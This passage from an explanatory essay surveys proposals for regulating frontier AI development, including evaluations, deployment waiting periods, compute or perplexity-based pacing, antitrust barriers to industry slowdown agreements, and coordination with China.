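1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
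3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give them roughly an employee's access.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing.** The government could stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match.

Companies would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had complied with the law. Amodei opposes any weakening of existing liability, but he and Mowshowitz agree that liability isn't enough by itself.

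Under the speed limit, a developer needs a way to prove when the wait began. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests sending an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights. The hash reveals nothing useful about the model, but any change to the weights would produce a different hash. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, with an exception for emergencies, such as a dangerous model that only the new model could counter. The developer could keep training the model during the wait, so the rule would slow the use of new models in research more than it slowed training.

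Lifland agrees with most of this but would handle pacing differently. He wants to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, because judgements about whether a particular model is safe enough will be hard to make and easy to dispute. Anthropic's trouble with its own thresholds supports his argument. If its staff could not decide whether a model had crossed a threshold they had set themselves, a regulator would find it at least as hard, and the company would have a strong reason to dispute the regulator's decision.

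OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers commit to keeping their models' perplexity above a common limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of four is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so a lower figure usually indicates a better model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think Pachocki's proposal would help, but less than other limits. A company could cheat by making a very capable model slightly worse at predicting text, for example by training it never to use the letter Z. Pachocki noted that perplexity would not capture any progress made after pretraining.

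### Why companies can't simply agree

The simplest way for the companies to set a common limit of this kind would be to sign an agreement, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who promise each other to delay products look a lot like a cartel. A company that slows down alone, as Anthropic did, avoids that risk because it makes no agreement.

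Good intentions are a poor defence in an antitrust case. An American engineers' society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would make buildings unsafe. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition is too dangerous. Courts do allow many joint safety standards, so an agreement on how to test a model would be much easier to defend than an agreement on when to train one.

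AI developers already face legal risk for supporting a slowdown. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

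This creates a problem for promises that depend on rivals. A clear statement that a company will slow down if the others do is more useful for safety than a vague one, but it also looks more like an offer to collude. A published policy that each company adopts separately is probably safer than a private deal. Irving argues that a company keeping a conditional promise also has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have slowed down, and that companies tend not to act on such evidence.

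A law avoids both problems because it binds each company directly, so the companies don't have to agree on anything among themselves. American companies are also generally free to lobby for such a law together.

### Can limits stop at the border?

American law would still not cover developers abroad. But limits on American developers would slow Chinese ones too, which weakens the usual objection that China would catch up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distil and less valuable methods and weights to steal. The slowdown would be only partial, because Chinese companies also do original research.

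Whether that is good enough depends on how long safety work will take. If it needs an extra year, the United States might use up its lead over China and still be roughly level. Lifland thinks it needs many years, far longer than the lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

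Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips, and he welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting incidents. But he considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI will bring great benefits. Lifland's plan tries to address the worry about China by resuming development if negotiations fail, but it has no similar provision for the medical and scientific advances that a pause would delay.

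Some people object to a global limit even if governments could agree on one. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the institutions needed to enforce a worldwide pause would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny. This is a serious objection to a ban on all AI research, which would require close surveillance of ordinary computers. It applies less to a limit on the largest training runs, because those need huge data centres that are visible to satellites. But if algorithms keep becoming six times as efficient each year, then after two years a run will need only a thirty-sixth of the computing power to produce the same result. Inspectors would then have to look for much smaller sites, and enforcement would become more intrusive the longer the limit lasted.
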